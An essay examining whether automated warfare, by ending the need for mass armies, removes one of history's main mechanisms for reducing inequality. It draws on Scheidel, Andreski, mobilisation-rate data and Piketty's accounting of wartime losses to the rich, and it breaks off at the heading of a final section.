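# Automated Warfare and Inequality: Can Inequality Still Fall If War No Longer Needs Mass Armies?

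## The argument and the measures it rests on

Some historians and economists hold that societies have become much more equal only after disasters such as wars that drew in most of the population, revolutions, state collapses and great epidemics. In the twentieth century, the wars mattered most. A common explanation is that governments needed millions of ordinary people to fight and to work in arms factories, and had to give them something in return. Automated warfare, in which machines do tasks that soldiers, analysts or military workers did (with or without a human approving each strike), could end that need. If it does, one of the few things that has ever greatly narrowed the gap between rich and poor will be gone, and it is unclear whether anything peaceful can replace it.

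The claim relies on the work of Walter Scheidel, a historian of ancient Rome at Stanford University, whose book *The Great Leveler* appeared in 2017. It combines that work with other people's ideas about drones and artificial intelligence. It also depends on measurements of inequality, some for societies that left hardly any records.

### Income, wealth and the Gini coefficient

Income is what a household receives over a year, while wealth is what it owns at a given moment, less its debts. Inequality in the two can differ widely within the same country. In the Netherlands in 2016, the Gini coefficient was 0.29 for income after tax and 0.89 for wealth, according to the economic historian Pim De Zwart in *The Global History of Inequality* (2019).

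The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). It is calculated by pairing each household with every household, including itself, and dividing the average income gap across these pairs by twice the average income. If nine households have incomes of $10,000 a year and a tenth has $90,000, the average gap is $14,400 and the average income is $18,000, so the Gini is 14,400 divided by 36,000, or 0.40.

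There are several ways to bring that figure down to 0.30.

| | Each of the nine | Richest household | Total income | Share of the richest | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10,000 | $90,000 | $180,000 | 50% | 0.40 |
| A disaster costs the richest a third of its income | $10,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 | 40% | 0.30 |
| The other nine earn half as much again | $15,000 | $90,000 | $225,000 | 40% | 0.30 |
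| A tax moves $18,000 from the richest to the rest | $12,000 | $72,000 | $180,000 | 40% | 0.30 |

The Gini can fall from 0.40 to 0.30 because the poor gained, or because a disaster made the rich poorer and left nobody better off. A central complaint in the classicist Victor Davis Hanson's review of Scheidel's book in Inference is that catastrophe impoverishes the wealthy without necessarily enriching the poor. This fits the fall of Rome better than the Black Death, after which the surviving workers' real wages typically doubled.

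The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Take your pick*, a review for the London Review of Books, lists other oddities. If one person in a large country took half of all income and everyone else shared the rest equally, the Gini would be 0.50, close to the figures for Brazil and Zimbabwe, which are very different societies. He writes that a war or epidemic that killed the poorest quarter of a population would also lower the Gini. This is often true, but removing three of the nine poorer households at the start of the example raises the figure to about 0.46. The result also depends on whom the historian counts. Scheidel cites a rough estimate of 0.38 for classical Athens, and Scott points out that it omits some eighty thousand slaves.

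Poor societies cannot have a very high Gini because even the poorest need enough income to survive. If average income is *a* times what a person needs to survive, and a tiny elite takes everything above that level, the Gini is about 1 − 1/*a*. The highest possible Gini is therefore about 0.50 when average income is twice subsistence, and 0.90 when it is ten times subsistence. The economists Branko Milanovic, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson call this ceiling the inequality possibility frontier. Ian Morris, a historian and colleague of Scheidel's, estimates it in RANE's *The Price We Pay for Better Living* (2017) at about 0.2 for bands of hunter-gatherers and about 0.45 for farming societies before industry. Historians have found that the average Gini in those farming societies was also roughly 0.45, so most of them were about as unequal as they could be. In a rich modern country with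 the same Gini, the poorest can live far above subsistence.

The other common measure is the top share, the part of all income or wealth that goes to the richest group, such as the top 1%. Historians can estimate it with less evidence, since the poor have left fewer records than the rich. But it doesn't measure changes among everybody else, and Scott adds that much of what the very rich earn is now held in shell companies and tax havens.

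### Scheidel's thesis

A compression, which Scheidel calls "leveling", is a large fall in inequality that lasts for years. For example, Morris puts the average income Gini of the industrial countries above 0.5 before 1914 and below 0.3 after 1945. Scheidel looked for the causes of compressions from the Stone Age onwards and found four kinds of violent shock, which he calls the Four Horsemen: mass-mobilisation war, in which a large part of the population serves; transformative revolution, such as the communist revolutions in Russia and China; state collapse; and lethal epidemics. One or more of the four drove every major compression in the record, according to *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality* (Scheidel, 2017), an extract from the book's introduction.

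Violence as such does not reduce inequality. Most wars, he writes, had no systematic effect on who owned what, and wars of plunder tended to enrich the victors' elites. Peasant revolts usually failed, and civil wars in developing countries tend to make incomes less equal. To reduce inequality, a war has to involve the whole of society, and as a rule only modern states could organise that. Only a few extreme events qualify, and the best-documented ones fall within a few decades after 1914. These events are also not independent of one another. Scott observes that the Russian and Chinese revolutions grew out of the First and Second World Wars, so two of the four categories might be reducible to one.

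Scheidel argues that stability between shocks favours the rich. Fortunes grow as parents pass them on to their children. Thomas Piketty, the French economist whose *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* prompted much of this debate, holds that in peacetime the return on capital normally exceeds economic growth, so owners pull ahead of people who live on wages. For most of history the rich also held political power or were close to those who did, and the state protected their wealth. Inequality rises again after a shock as the population recovers from plague, a new state replaces the fallen one, or the high tax rates and strong unions produced by a war fade with time.

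Scheidel told Cory Scarola, in *Income Inequality Is Likely Here to Stay*, that peaceful mechanisms are good at holding inequality at a given level, but that he knows of no good example of a society that used them to reduce it without a shock. On this view, Sweden's policies maintain a low level of inequality that the upheavals of the last century helped to create, so an American government that copied them would be attempting the harder task of reducing inequality.

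### His forecast, and the sentence about thermonuclear war

He thinks none of the four shocks is likely to return soon. He told Scarola that if another war comes it will not be one "with millions of people in trenches". According to Duncan Green's (2017) summary of the book in *The Great Leveller*, a post on an Oxfam blog, weapons have become so lethal that future wars will either stay confined or wipe out humanity, and neither would reduce inequality in anything like the way the world wars did. No revolution on the scale of the communist ones is in sight, state collapse now threatens mainly poorer countries, and medicine makes another Black Death improbable.

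The book's most quoted line is "Only all-out thermonuclear war might fundamentally reset the existing distribution of resources." In Scientific American's *Is Nuclear War the Only Cure for Inequality?*, John Horgan read it as a choice between inequality and apocalypse and called the book's pessimism irresponsible. Scheidel told George Eaton (2017), in *Is catastrophe the only cure for inequality?*, that critics had taken the sentence out of context. He had asked which kind of future war could still reduce inequality, and nuclear war was the only candidate he could think of. He was saying that ordinary future wars would do little for equality, not recommending nuclear war. In VICE's *One Recipe for a More Equal World*, he also left room for slow improvement, pointing to Latin America in the early 2000s and to egregious features of the American tax code that a government could fix.

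Artificial intelligence hardly enters this forecast about war. When asked about it in The Economist's *Can inequality only be fixed by war, revolution or plague?* (2018), Scheidel talked about work and ownership. He said education might help some people keep up, but "someone owns the robots", and the gains would flow to the owners. Others have linked the technology to armies. In *AI in War and Work Reordering Society*, the historian Harold James (2023) argued that the mass armies that followed the French Revolution democratised both war and politics, and asked how unmanned weapons would affect politics. The economist Noah Smith had already written in *Drones are about to upheave society* (2014) that the gun let a farmer with two weeks' training shoot a nobleman who had prepared for war all his life. For centuries after that, states won by motivating large numbers of people, and Smith thought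 the autonomous drone might end that period.

The two arguments do not fit together perfectly. If Scheidel is right that lethal weapons had already ruled out another mass war by 2017, then automating the battlefield would change less, and most of automation's effect on inequality would have to come through the suppression of revolt.

### The four premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

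1. Nearly all large compressions came with violent shocks.
2. War and revolution compressed inequality largely because rulers needed, or feared, large numbers of people.
3. AI removes that need and that fear.
4. Peaceful mechanisms, such as taxation, schooling or land reform by law, are too weak to do the work alone.

Therefore large compressions become unlikely.

Premise 1 is a claim about the historical record, so testing it requires looking for compressions that happened without a disaster as well as those that followed one. Daniel Hoyer (2018), in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, faults Scheidel for collecting favourable cases and passing quickly over awkward ones. Portugal largely escaped the violence of the Second World War, yet inequality there fell dramatically during the war, for reasons that Scheidel says "remain to be explained". Several Latin American countries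 became more equal for a while in the 1950s and 1960s with no recent shock of their own. Because the premise is limited to "nearly all" cases, a few exceptions do not refute it, but how many it can allow depends on how large and lasting a fall must be to count. De Zwart also notes that the evidence comes mostly from Europe and the Americas, and doubts that the same explanations apply to Africa and Asia.

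Even a perfect correlation would not establish the cause. The economist Gregory Clark, whom Horgan quotes, objected that Scheidel had found regularities without mechanisms, which makes any projection uncertain. Premise 2 supplies only one of several possible mechanisms. Scheidel's list of what destroyed elite fortunes in the world wars includes bombing, confiscatory taxes, government control of the economy, inflation and the breakdown of trade. Bombs and inflation can ruin an owner however small the army is. Wider voting rights, stronger unions and the welfare state, which he also credits to the wars, look much more like concessions a government makes to people whose service it needs. For premise 2 to hold, this bargaining must account for a large part of the fall in inequality. If destruction caused most of the fall, a war between machines that destroyed enough factories could also reduce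 inequality, and premise 2 would fail.

The same premise also includes the fear of revolution among the rich. Scheidel told VICE that after 1917 the well-off in Western Europe were frightened of communists at home, and that this led to early welfare measures. Castro's expropriations in Cuba later caused similar fear among the rich of Peru, Chile and Mexico. He adds that the end of the Cold War roughly coincided with the renewed rise in inequality. The timing alone is weak evidence, since much else changed in the 1980s. Evidence that governments with more to fear conceded more would be stronger.

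Premise 3 requires machines to replace people in war, in long wars as well as short ones, and in the factories and repair shops behind the front. So far, machines may only have made each person more effective. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) rejects the premise, arguing that Western nations have put too much faith in unmanned systems and that a major war may still demand human mass. For a ruling elite to lose its fear of revolt, it would have to be able to put one down without relying on soldiers and police who might refuse, and rebels would have to gain less from cheap machines than the elite does. Smith's history of the gun can support either side here, because the gun was a cheap weapon that made untrained people dangerous.

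Premise 4 relies on much the same historical record as premise 1 and adds the forecast that peaceful policy will keep failing to do what it failed to do before. Milanovic disputes that record, crediting schooling, urbanisation and the higher taxes that ageing populations require with part of the twentieth-century fall in inequality. Testing his view against Scheidel's is hard because, as Scheidel concedes, the effects of the world wars and communism reached even bystander countries and lasted long after 1945, so few modern cases are free of them. Hoyer objects that Scheidel examines land reform, debt relief, democracy and education mostly one at a time, and that nobody has tested what a combination of them would achieve if governments kept it up for decades. Scheidel himself allows that societies may yet discover or design an equally powerful peaceful mechanism, but premise 4 assumes they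 will not do so in time to matter.

Even if all four hold, the conclusion is only that inequality is unlikely to fall. Epidemics or state collapse could still reduce it, and countries that are fairly equal now might stay so.

The conclusion doesn't imply that the old way of reducing inequality was good. The reduction may not have been worth the lives lost, and Scott reports roughly a hundred million deaths for the Russian and Chinese revolutions alone. "I am not advocating war," Scheidel says in Stanford News' *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality*. Hanson asks why equality should remain a goal at all if it arrives only through barbarism, but one bad way of reaching equality isn't a reason to give up the goal. Morris's objection is stronger. He argues that inequality has usually risen along with ordinary people's standard of living, and that the greater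 problem of this century is that living standards have stopped rising for many people. Someone who agrees with him could accept all four premises and still worry mainly about that stagnation.

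## What makes a war a mass-mobilisation war

Premise 2 applies to mass-mobilisation wars, the only wars that count as levellers in Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*. Historians usually identify such a war by its mobilisation rate, the share of the total population in the armed forces. In 1945 the Soviet Union had slightly larger forces than the United States, 12.5 million people against 12.1 million. But the American rate was higher, at 9% against 7%, according to History News Network's *war is a force that we can measure*.

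A common threshold for a mass-mobilisation war is 2% of the total population in uniform at one time. This looks low because the total includes children, old people and women, few of whom served in most wars. If men of fighting age make up a fifth of the population, a rate of 2% means that one in ten of them is in uniform at a time. Over a long war, the share who serve at some point is higher, since recruits replace the dead and wounded.

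A war can be very bloody or very long without being a mass-mobilisation war. Spain fought the Dutch Republic for most of eighty years with an army that relied heavily on foreigners. A war of conquest may or may not involve many of the conqueror's people, and it also differs because the victor can make the defeated pay for it.

The mobilisation rate can also mislead. The longest series of rates comes from *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, by the political economists Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012). Its highest figure is for Sweden in 1632, during the Thirty Years' War, when the army equalled 19% of the population. But Sweden hired most of its soldiers abroad, and in several of the key battles late in that war, more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command were foreign. A king who hires foreign soldiers has to find the money, but he doesn't have to offer his own subjects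 anything for their service. The rate also leaves out munitions workers, whom a modern war requires in huge numbers.

### Andreski's hypothesis

The classic account of the link between military service and equality is *Military Organization and Society* (1954), by the sociologist Stanislav Andreski. According to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), the book argues that economic power ultimately depends on the ability to compel people by violence, and that those who control this ability nearly always form the top layer of society. On this view, a few families will own most of the land where a few armoured horsemen decide battles. Ordinary men can demand a larger share when the state needs every able-bodied man to fight. Andreski called the proportion of people who do military service the military participation ratio. Political scientists still use the measure; Margulies's *Drafting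 restraint* applies it to whether conscription makes leaders slower to start wars.

Besides the number of people who serve, Andreski considered how strictly an army subordinates its members, and he thought that armed forces make a society more hierarchical as they grow. In 1954 he expected future armies to draw on much of the population, but he still expected stratification to increase. He wrote that the growing advantage of organised forces over unarmed civilians would make "keeping down the population of the world fairly easy". Soldiers gain bargaining power only if they can withhold their service or turn their weapons on their commanders, and disciplined conscripts may be able to do neither, even in a large army.

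### Ordinary wars before 1914

Most wars before 1914 did not involve a large share of the population, so Andreski's hypothesis gives no reason to expect them to reduce inequality. In Germany they seem to have increased it. Schaff (2020), in *When ‘the State Made War’, what Happened to Economic Inequality?*, used tax records to measure the distribution of wealth in 72 towns and villages between 1400 and 1800, and combined them with the dates and places of 687 battles and sieges. He counted only conflicts between major powers such as princes and imperial cities, not private feuds or popular revolts. A single town had little influence over when these larger wars broke out, so its own inequality is less likely to have caused them.

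Towns more exposed to war became more unequal. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure went with a rise of 0.15 standard deviations in the Gini. The effect is modest, but wars were frequent, and by Schaff's rough calculation they could explain almost three-quarters of the rise in German inequality in the century before the Thirty Years' War began in 1618.

He attributes the rise to the cost of defence. A town near the fighting needed walls, cannon and guards whether or not anyone attacked it. Nuremberg built a second city wall in 1452, just after a war with a neighbouring margrave, and installed cannon at every gate. The small town of Altenburg strengthened its wall and moat during a war in which it was not directly involved. Towns paid for their defences with regressive taxes, which take a larger share from the poor than from the rich, and with credit, which also favoured the rich.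 War also reduced inequality by destroying property, but in ordinary wars the destruction was too local to outweigh the taxes.

The Thirty Years' War was destructive enough to reduce inequality rather than raise it. In the later version of the study, *Warfare and economic inequality* (2022), Schaff still calls it a great equaliser, but "an exception and not the rule".

Schaff presents his results as a challenge to the belief that war reduces inequality, for which he cites Scheidel among others. Scheidel's claim is narrower, since he had already written that most wars had no systematic effect. The German evidence goes further and suggests that ordinary wars increased inequality. The Thirty Years' War, the exception, is a bigger problem for the argument about automated warfare. If it reduced wealth inequality because it ruined so many people, it did so without any ruler having to reward a mass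 of citizens for their service.

In *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years*, McCoy, Birch and colleagues (2025) compared house sizes at 770 archaeological sites, treating fortifications as a sign of war and calculating a Gini for the houses within each settlement. Among societies with less collective government in Southwest Asia, the Gini was 0.406 for fortified settlements and 0.299 for unfortified ones. Fortified settlements also had the higher Gini in the southeast of North America, at 0.270 against 0.200.

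The earliest fortified settlements, by contrast, were about as equal as unfortified ones, or slightly more equal. Their governments tended to be more collective, and a shortage of workers limited farming, whereas land was scarce in the places where war went with inequality. McCoy and colleagues speculate that allies were worth more where people were scarce. This resembles Andreski's reasoning, but walls are a crude proxy for war and don't show what share of the inhabitants fought. War may also not be the explanation for either pattern.

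### Mass armies before the railway

Four earlier cases are harder to classify because large armies fought in all of them. Scheidel discusses each, and they don't support any simple rule.

Athens is the most favourable case for Andreski. Citizens of middling means fought as hoplites, the heavy infantry, and poorer ones rowed the warships. The argument linking military service to rights was already familiar there. Onorato and colleagues find its earliest known statement in an anonymous Athenian pamphlet of the fifth century BC, once attributed to Xenophon. Athens was also a democracy, and it made its richest citizens pay for warships and festivals. But there is no reliable estimate of inequality before the fleet existed, so nobody can show that inequality fell.

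Historians also dispute how many people hoplite warfare involved. ACOUP's *Collections* (2026), a series on a military history blog, cites an estimate by Victor Davis Hanson, a leading proponent of the view that hoplites were a broad class of farmers. He put hoplites with full citizenship at about 20% of the adult residents of Boeotia, the region north-west of Athens. If half of those adults were women, that is about two men in five, so most men were outside the group that is supposed to have made Greece equal.

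Military service and political rights sometimes expanded together in Greek cities. But Scheidel (2005), in *Military commitments and political bargaining in ancient Greece*, concluded from comparisons with other societies that the number of people a state mobilises may depend more on the type of state than on the type of regime. A city-state with a small territory can call out most of its men whether or not they can vote.

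Republican Rome is the clearest counterexample. In its last two centuries the republic often had more than a tenth of its adult male citizens under arms, yet inequality grew. Senators and commanders took much of the plunder and bought land, which they worked with people the armies had enslaved. After the victory over Macedon in 167 BC, Rome also stopped collecting its direct tax on citizens, which relieved the rich of a burden. The state still needed its soldiers, but it could pay for its wars with other people's money and did not have to take much from its own elite.

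In China, the kingdoms of the Warring States period (roughly 475 to 221 BC) fought with huge infantry armies of peasants. The most successful kingdom, Qin, curbed its hereditary nobles, registered peasant households for tax and military service, and rewarded soldiers with land and rank. These reforms may have reduced inequality for a time, but families could now sell their land. Dong Zhongshu, a scholar of the Han dynasty that followed, blamed the Qin reforms for a countryside where the rich owned field upon field and the poor lacked even room to stick an awl in the ground.

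The American Civil War of 1861–65 easily passes the 2% threshold on both sides. It ended slavery without compensating slaveholders, which wiped out the largest asset of the richest people in the South. The Union also mobilised a large army and won, but its manufacturers and financiers profited from the war, and Congress let the wartime income tax lapse in 1872. The fall in inequality came in the defeated South. It resulted from emancipation and military ruin, and owed little to what white Southern soldiers could demand for their service.

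A high mobilisation rate is therefore not enough. It also seems to matter whether the state has to raise the money at home and whether anything stops the rich from buying up what the soldiers receive. Scheidel's remark that, as a rule, only modern states could organise a war of the whole society fits these cases, but it does not identify which modern feature made the difference.

### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

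Onorato and colleagues think transport determined how large armies could be. Before the railway, soldiers could march to a battle, but their food had to come from the surrounding land or by wagon, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways removed that limit, and the telegraph made it possible to command armies of that size. Later inventions, including radar, lasers and satellites, allowed states to deliver explosives accurately from far away, which made massed soldiers near the target less useful and more vulnerable. In the late 1970s, Soviet planners already worried that American precision weapons would defeat their plan to push a mass army westwards across Europe.

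To test this, they collected army sizes for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Their figures exclude reserves, colonial troops and police. They tried wherever possible to leave out soldiers who existed only on paper, because states exaggerate their strength. The averages below are for years when a great power was at war.

| Century | Observations | Average army | Average mobilisation rate | Highest rate |
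|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 69 | 95,000 | 1.8% | 19.0% |
| 18th | 152 | 180,000 | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| 19th | 80 | 482,000 | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| 20th | 142 | 2,763,000 | 3.4% | 16.1% |

Armies grew fivefold between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, but populations grew too, and the average share of people serving hardly changed until the twentieth century.

Onorato and colleagues then estimated how far the rate shifted at three dates: 1789, for the French Revolution; 1859, when France first made significant military use of railways, in Italy; and 1970, for the modern cruise missile. They gave each country its own baseline, so that a permanently militarised state could not distort the result. In percentage points, the estimate is

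rate = country's baseline + 0.3 (from 1789) + 2.1 (from 1859) − 2.0 (from 1970).

A country with a baseline of 1.6%, the eighteenth-century average, would have a wartime rate of 1.9% after the Revolution, 4.0% in the railway age and 2.0% after 1970. The standard errors are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points respectively. The rise at 1789 could easily be due to chance, but the other two shifts are unlikely to be. These figures come from the 2013 revision of the working paper. The published article, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), reaches the same conclusions about the Revolution, railways and precision weapons.

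Many other things changed after 1859, so the date alone is weak evidence for a cause. The second test therefore uses the length of each country's railway track and the year it acquired cruise missiles. An extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. Controlling for track length reduces the post-1859 rise in army size from about 2 million to 219,000, which is no longer statistically significant. The rise in the mobilisation rate falls from 2.1 percentage points to 1.2 and remains significant. On these estimates, railways account for most of the growth in armies but less than half of the growth in the share of people who served.

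States might have built railways because they wanted big armies, rather than railways making big armies possible. Onorato and colleagues answer that governments expecting war tended to nationalise railways, and that nationalised networks grew more slowly than private ones. They also compare the British army with the British navy, which did not travel by train. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150% and the army by 1,231%.

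The estimate for 1970 is much less secure. Great powers fought few wars after that date, and those wars seldom required large armies. Onorato and colleagues note that France never faced a conflict that would have required one. Substituting nuclear weapons for cruise missiles gives similar results, so it is unclear from the data which weapon mattered. When Onorato and colleagues leave out both world wars, the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears, while the link with railways mostly remains. They also find no significant association between cruise missiles and the end of conscription. In the online appendix, they add that the figures for China may be inflated.

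Only Britain has an unbroken series long enough for a statistical search for turning points, which fall in 1914 and 1954. The authors consider these dates broadly consistent with their account, but the second is sixteen years before their date for precision weapons and would fit nuclear weapons or the end of the Korean War at least as well.

Many scholars date the mass army from the French Revolution, when the government declared the *levée en masse*, the conscription of the nation, in 1793. Onorato and colleagues put the French army at 732,000 men in 1794, or 2.7% of the population. That was twice as many men as in 1747, but the population had also grown, so the share was only about 60% higher. The share fell to 1.7% the next year, returned to 2.7% in 1812, and by 1918 was six times the 1812 level.

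These figures depend on how many soldiers there actually were. Piano and Rouanet, in *Drafting the Great Army*, cite a nineteenth-century source according to which the army approached 600,000 men and then doubled before 1794, which would put the rate above 4%. They also report that many Frenchmen avoided serving. Complicit doctors certified healthy men as ill, and bachelors paid widows to marry them because the law exempted husbands. Army leaders complained that 200,000 draftees had deserted. Eloranta and Hoffman nevertheless conclude, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, that the period's conflicts changed the nature of warfare. That can be true of tactics and war aims even if the share of people in uniform rose only briefly.

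Who served may matter as much for inequality as how many served. Napoleon let the wealthy buy replacements, a practice France abolished only in 1872. In most of Europe, the middle and upper classes did not serve alongside peasants and the urban poor until the late nineteenth century. Onorato and colleagues found that longer railways were associated with universal conscription, which the rich could not buy their way out of, but not with conscription in general. A war in which the poor fight and the rich pay substitutes can pass the 2% threshold, but the case for taxing the rich in return differs from the one later governments faced.

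If their account is right, the era of the mass army lasted about a century and was ending before AI could have contributed much to its decline. Premise 3 would then describe the last stage of a change that began with guided missiles.

### Cheap weapons and costly ones

George Orwell proposed a related theory about the price of weapons in his October 1945 essay "You and the Atom Bomb". He argued that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance, as long as nobody can counter it. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades as democratic ones. He thought the musket had made the American and French revolutions possible. The atomic bomb was so costly that only a few states could build it, and he expected those states to dominate everyone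 else in a permanent "cold war".

The ancient world's switch from bronze to iron is a test, because the two metals had very different prices. Bronze is mostly copper with about 12% tin, and the main source of tin for the eastern Mediterranean was in what is now Afghanistan. According to Broadstreet's *Blood and Iron*, bronze weapons therefore stayed largely in the hands of the wealthy. Iron ore is common, and in places that switched to iron, the number of separate states within a given area more than doubled. This suggests that large kingdoms found it harder to hold on to their subjects.

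In *When technology levels*, Castañeda Garza (2026) compared Gini coefficients of wealth for ancient settlements across Eurasia. Within the same locality, iron was associated with a Gini 0.07 to 0.10 lower, and bronze with no change. To separate the effect of weapons from that of farming, he held constant how easily an elite could seize the harvest. The plough, cavalry and writing were not associated with lower inequality either. He calls the findings exploratory, and they come mainly from the Iron Age Mediterranean and Britain. Andreski's mechanism is one of several that would produce these results. Iron also made cheap axes and sickles, which could have helped poor farmers without arming them, and the smaller states that came with iron may have had less to give their elites.

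Orwell's rule fits the twentieth century badly. The states that built the most tanks, battleships and bombers in the world wars also had the highest mobilisation rates, and they became more equal. Those weapons were expensive, but they also took millions of people to make, supply and operate, so a weapon's price is a poor guide to how many people an army needs. Some small drones may be cheap and also need few people, which would be a new combination. Such weapons could give many groups the means to use force without making any government depend on its citizens to fight.

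## How the world wars cut the fortunes of the rich

The countries that built the most tanks and bombers became more equal partly because their richest citizens lost so much money. Around 1910, the richest 1% owned roughly 60% of private wealth in France, 70% in Britain and 45% in the United States, according to Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. By the 1970s their share was between 20% and 30% in all three countries, according to *Wealth and History* (Waldenström 2021). Piketty attributes the losses of capital to shocks between 1914 and 1945: the two wars, the Russian Revolution, the Great Depression, and the new taxes, regulations and capital controls that followed. Daniel Waldenström, a Swedish economist, agrees that the share fell but disputes Piketty's explanation.

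In Japan, the top 1%'s share of all income fell from 19.9% in 1938 to 6.4% in 1945, according to Scheidel's book, and stayed low after the war. These figures measure income rather than wealth, but much of that income came from property. The Japanese government took control of industries that family-owned conglomerates, the *zaibatsu*, had run. Iacono's *Book Review*, citing Scheidel, reports that this directly reduced incomes from capital and also led to very rapid inflation.

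Whether premise 2 holds depends partly on which channels caused these losses.

### Piketty's accounting

Piketty and the economist Gabriel Zucman estimated that British national wealth fell from 719% of a year's national income in 1910 to 208% in 1950. They attributed the fall to physical destruction, low saving, and a drop in the value of surviving assets.

Britain's national income grew by about three-quarters after inflation between 1910 and 1950, so its 1910 wealth, left untouched, would have equalled only 409% of income in 1950. Forty years of saving added 75 percentage points and war damage removed 19, which should have left about 465%. The actual figure was 208%, and Piketty and Zucman count the missing 256 points (the figures are rounded) as capital losses, including losses on foreign assets. The British would also have had to save another 235 points to keep wealth at its 1910 ratio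 to income, and the table lists this shortfall as "low saving".

| | Wealth as % of income, 1910 | Wealth as % of income, 1950 | Part of the fall due to destruction | Due to low saving | Due to capital losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 719% | 208% | 4% | 46% | 50% |
| France | 747% | 261% | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Germany | 637% | 223% | 29% | 31% | 40% |

In the United States, wealth fell only from 469% to 380% of income. The war destroyed almost nothing there, and American asset prices rose slightly relative to other prices.

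The capital losses are a residual, whatever saving and destruction cannot explain. Any error in the 1910 estimate therefore ends up in the figure for capital losses, which matters in the dispute with Waldenström.

### Destruction and lost foreign assets

Bombs and shells account for about a quarter of the fall in France and Germany and almost none of it in Britain. Even heavy destruction reduces inequality only if the rich lose a larger share of their wealth than other people do. Waldenström cites a study by Heldring, Robinson and Whitfill, which found that German bombing in the Second World War lowered wealth inequality in northern England. The bombing also raised support for the Labour Party, so some of the effect may have come through politics.

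Between 1910 and about 1950, Britain and France lost almost all their net foreign wealth (foreign assets minus debts to foreigners), which had been worth almost two years of national income in Britain and more than one in France. Governments at war needed foreign currency for food and munitions, and they got some of it by making citizens exchange foreign shares and bonds for domestic ones. In 1918 the Bolsheviks repudiated the Russian state's debts, much of which French savers held. Investors lost other holdings when the colonial empires ended. *Global Wealth Accumulation and Ownership Patterns, 1800-2025* (Bauluz, Brassac and colleagues, 2025) shows that the United States replaced Europe as the leading owner of foreign wealth over the same decades.

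A family that swapped American railway shares for government bonds was no poorer on the day of the exchange, but it now depended on its own government to repay the bonds in money that still had value.

### Inflation, rent control and nationalisation

French prices rose by about 13% a year between 1913 and 1950, which made them about 92 times as high (1.13³⁷) by the end of the period. Someone who bought a French government bond for 10,000 francs in 1913, at 3% interest, received 300 francs a year. By 1950, 300 francs bought only what about 3 francs had bought in 1913.

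- The 10,000 francs would buy in 1950 what 109 francs had bought in 1913.
- The yearly interest of 300 francs would buy what about 3 francs had bought.
- All 37 interest payments together would have bought about 2,280 francs' worth of goods at 1913 prices, against 11,100 francs' worth if prices had not risen.
- An owner who spent nothing and reinvested all the interest at 3% would still have had only about 324 francs in 1913 money.

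At 3% inflation, roughly the British rate over the same years, the principal would have kept a third of its value, and reinvesting the interest would have preserved its full value. Inflation therefore explains far more of the losses in France than in Britain.

Government bonds made up about a third of the average Parisian estate. Inflation reduced the real value of these bonds and shrank the government's debt by the same amount, so it moved wealth from bondholders to taxpayers without destroying any.

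Rent control had a similar effect on landlords. A French law of 1798 required officials to value a rented building at twenty times its yearly return, so one that brought in 5,000 francs a year was valued at 100,000. If a government freezes the rent while other prices double, the rent and the building's value both lose half their purchasing power. The tenant gains what the landlord loses, and the building is undamaged. Limits on prices and dividends affect shareholders in a comparable way.

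After 1945 the French state also took over the coal mines, the electricity companies, the largest deposit banks and the carmaker Renault. Nationalisation makes owners poorer only if they receive less than the business is worth. The government confiscated Renault, accusing its founder of collaborating with Germany. Most shareholders in the other companies received bonds, so their losses depended on the terms and on later inflation.

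### Taxes and the failure to recover

Fortunes had recovered from earlier wars, and evidence from Paris bears on why they did not after 1945. Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal (2017), in *The End of the Rentiers*, used inheritance records from 1842 to 1957 to study rentiers, people who could live on inherited wealth and still leave a fortune behind. They concluded that rentiers still existed but had become poor. In the second half of the nineteenth century, the yearly capital income of the median member of the richest 1% could pay about 35 workers for a year. After the Second World War it could pay fewer than two, even before tax.

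To find the cause, Piketty and colleagues simulated an heir who lives for thirty years after inheriting. The heir earns the average return on a portfolio of property, government bonds and shares, and saves a third of that income. Before 1914, saving this much was enough to keep the family rich indefinitely. The researchers then added the taxes France levied to the simulation.

Income tax cut large French fortunes more than inheritance tax did. Inheritance tax came only once a generation, and from the 1930s the law capped it at 25% of what a child inherited. An heir could offset that by saving an extra 1% of their wealth each year. France introduced an annual income tax in 1915 to pay for the war, and its top rate reached 20% by the end of the First World War and 70% by the end of the Second. In 1928, the simulated heirs were paying almost 28% of their income in tax, while they had paid about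 8% of their inheritances. Together, the two taxes took almost 40% of their capital income between the wars and closer to 60% after 1945.

Piketty and colleagues conclude that taxes explain about half of the decline in the capital incomes of the rich. Without taxes, they write, Parisian fortunes would have regained their pre-war position before the Great Depression. Some of their own simulations make this hard to believe. In these, a family that saved a third of its income and never paid tax could have spent each year the equivalent of 42 years of labour on the eve of the First World War, but only 2.5 in 1951 and 6 in 1986. One reason for the fall is that wages rose at least ninetyfold in money terms between 1912 and 1947, while the average Parisian estate grew only 6.5-fold.

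Taxes made more difference to families that tried hard to rebuild. If a family had paid no tax and saved 84% of its income from 1842 onwards, the shocks would still have cut its fortune to the equivalent of about 5 years of labour in 1951, but the fortune would have recovered to 24 years by 1986. With the actual taxes, the best saving rate that Piketty and colleagues found was 71%, and the family's fortune was still below 7 years in 1986.

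Most of these channels did not depend directly on the number of soldiers. A government that needs a lot of money quickly may sell foreign assets, print money, freeze rents and raise taxes whether it is paying for infantry or drones. An automated war could still shrink the fortunes of the rich if it were long and expensive enough. Soldiers' bargaining power is most likely to have mattered for the high tax rates, because governments kept them for decades after the wars and voters had to accept them.

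### Waldenström's objection

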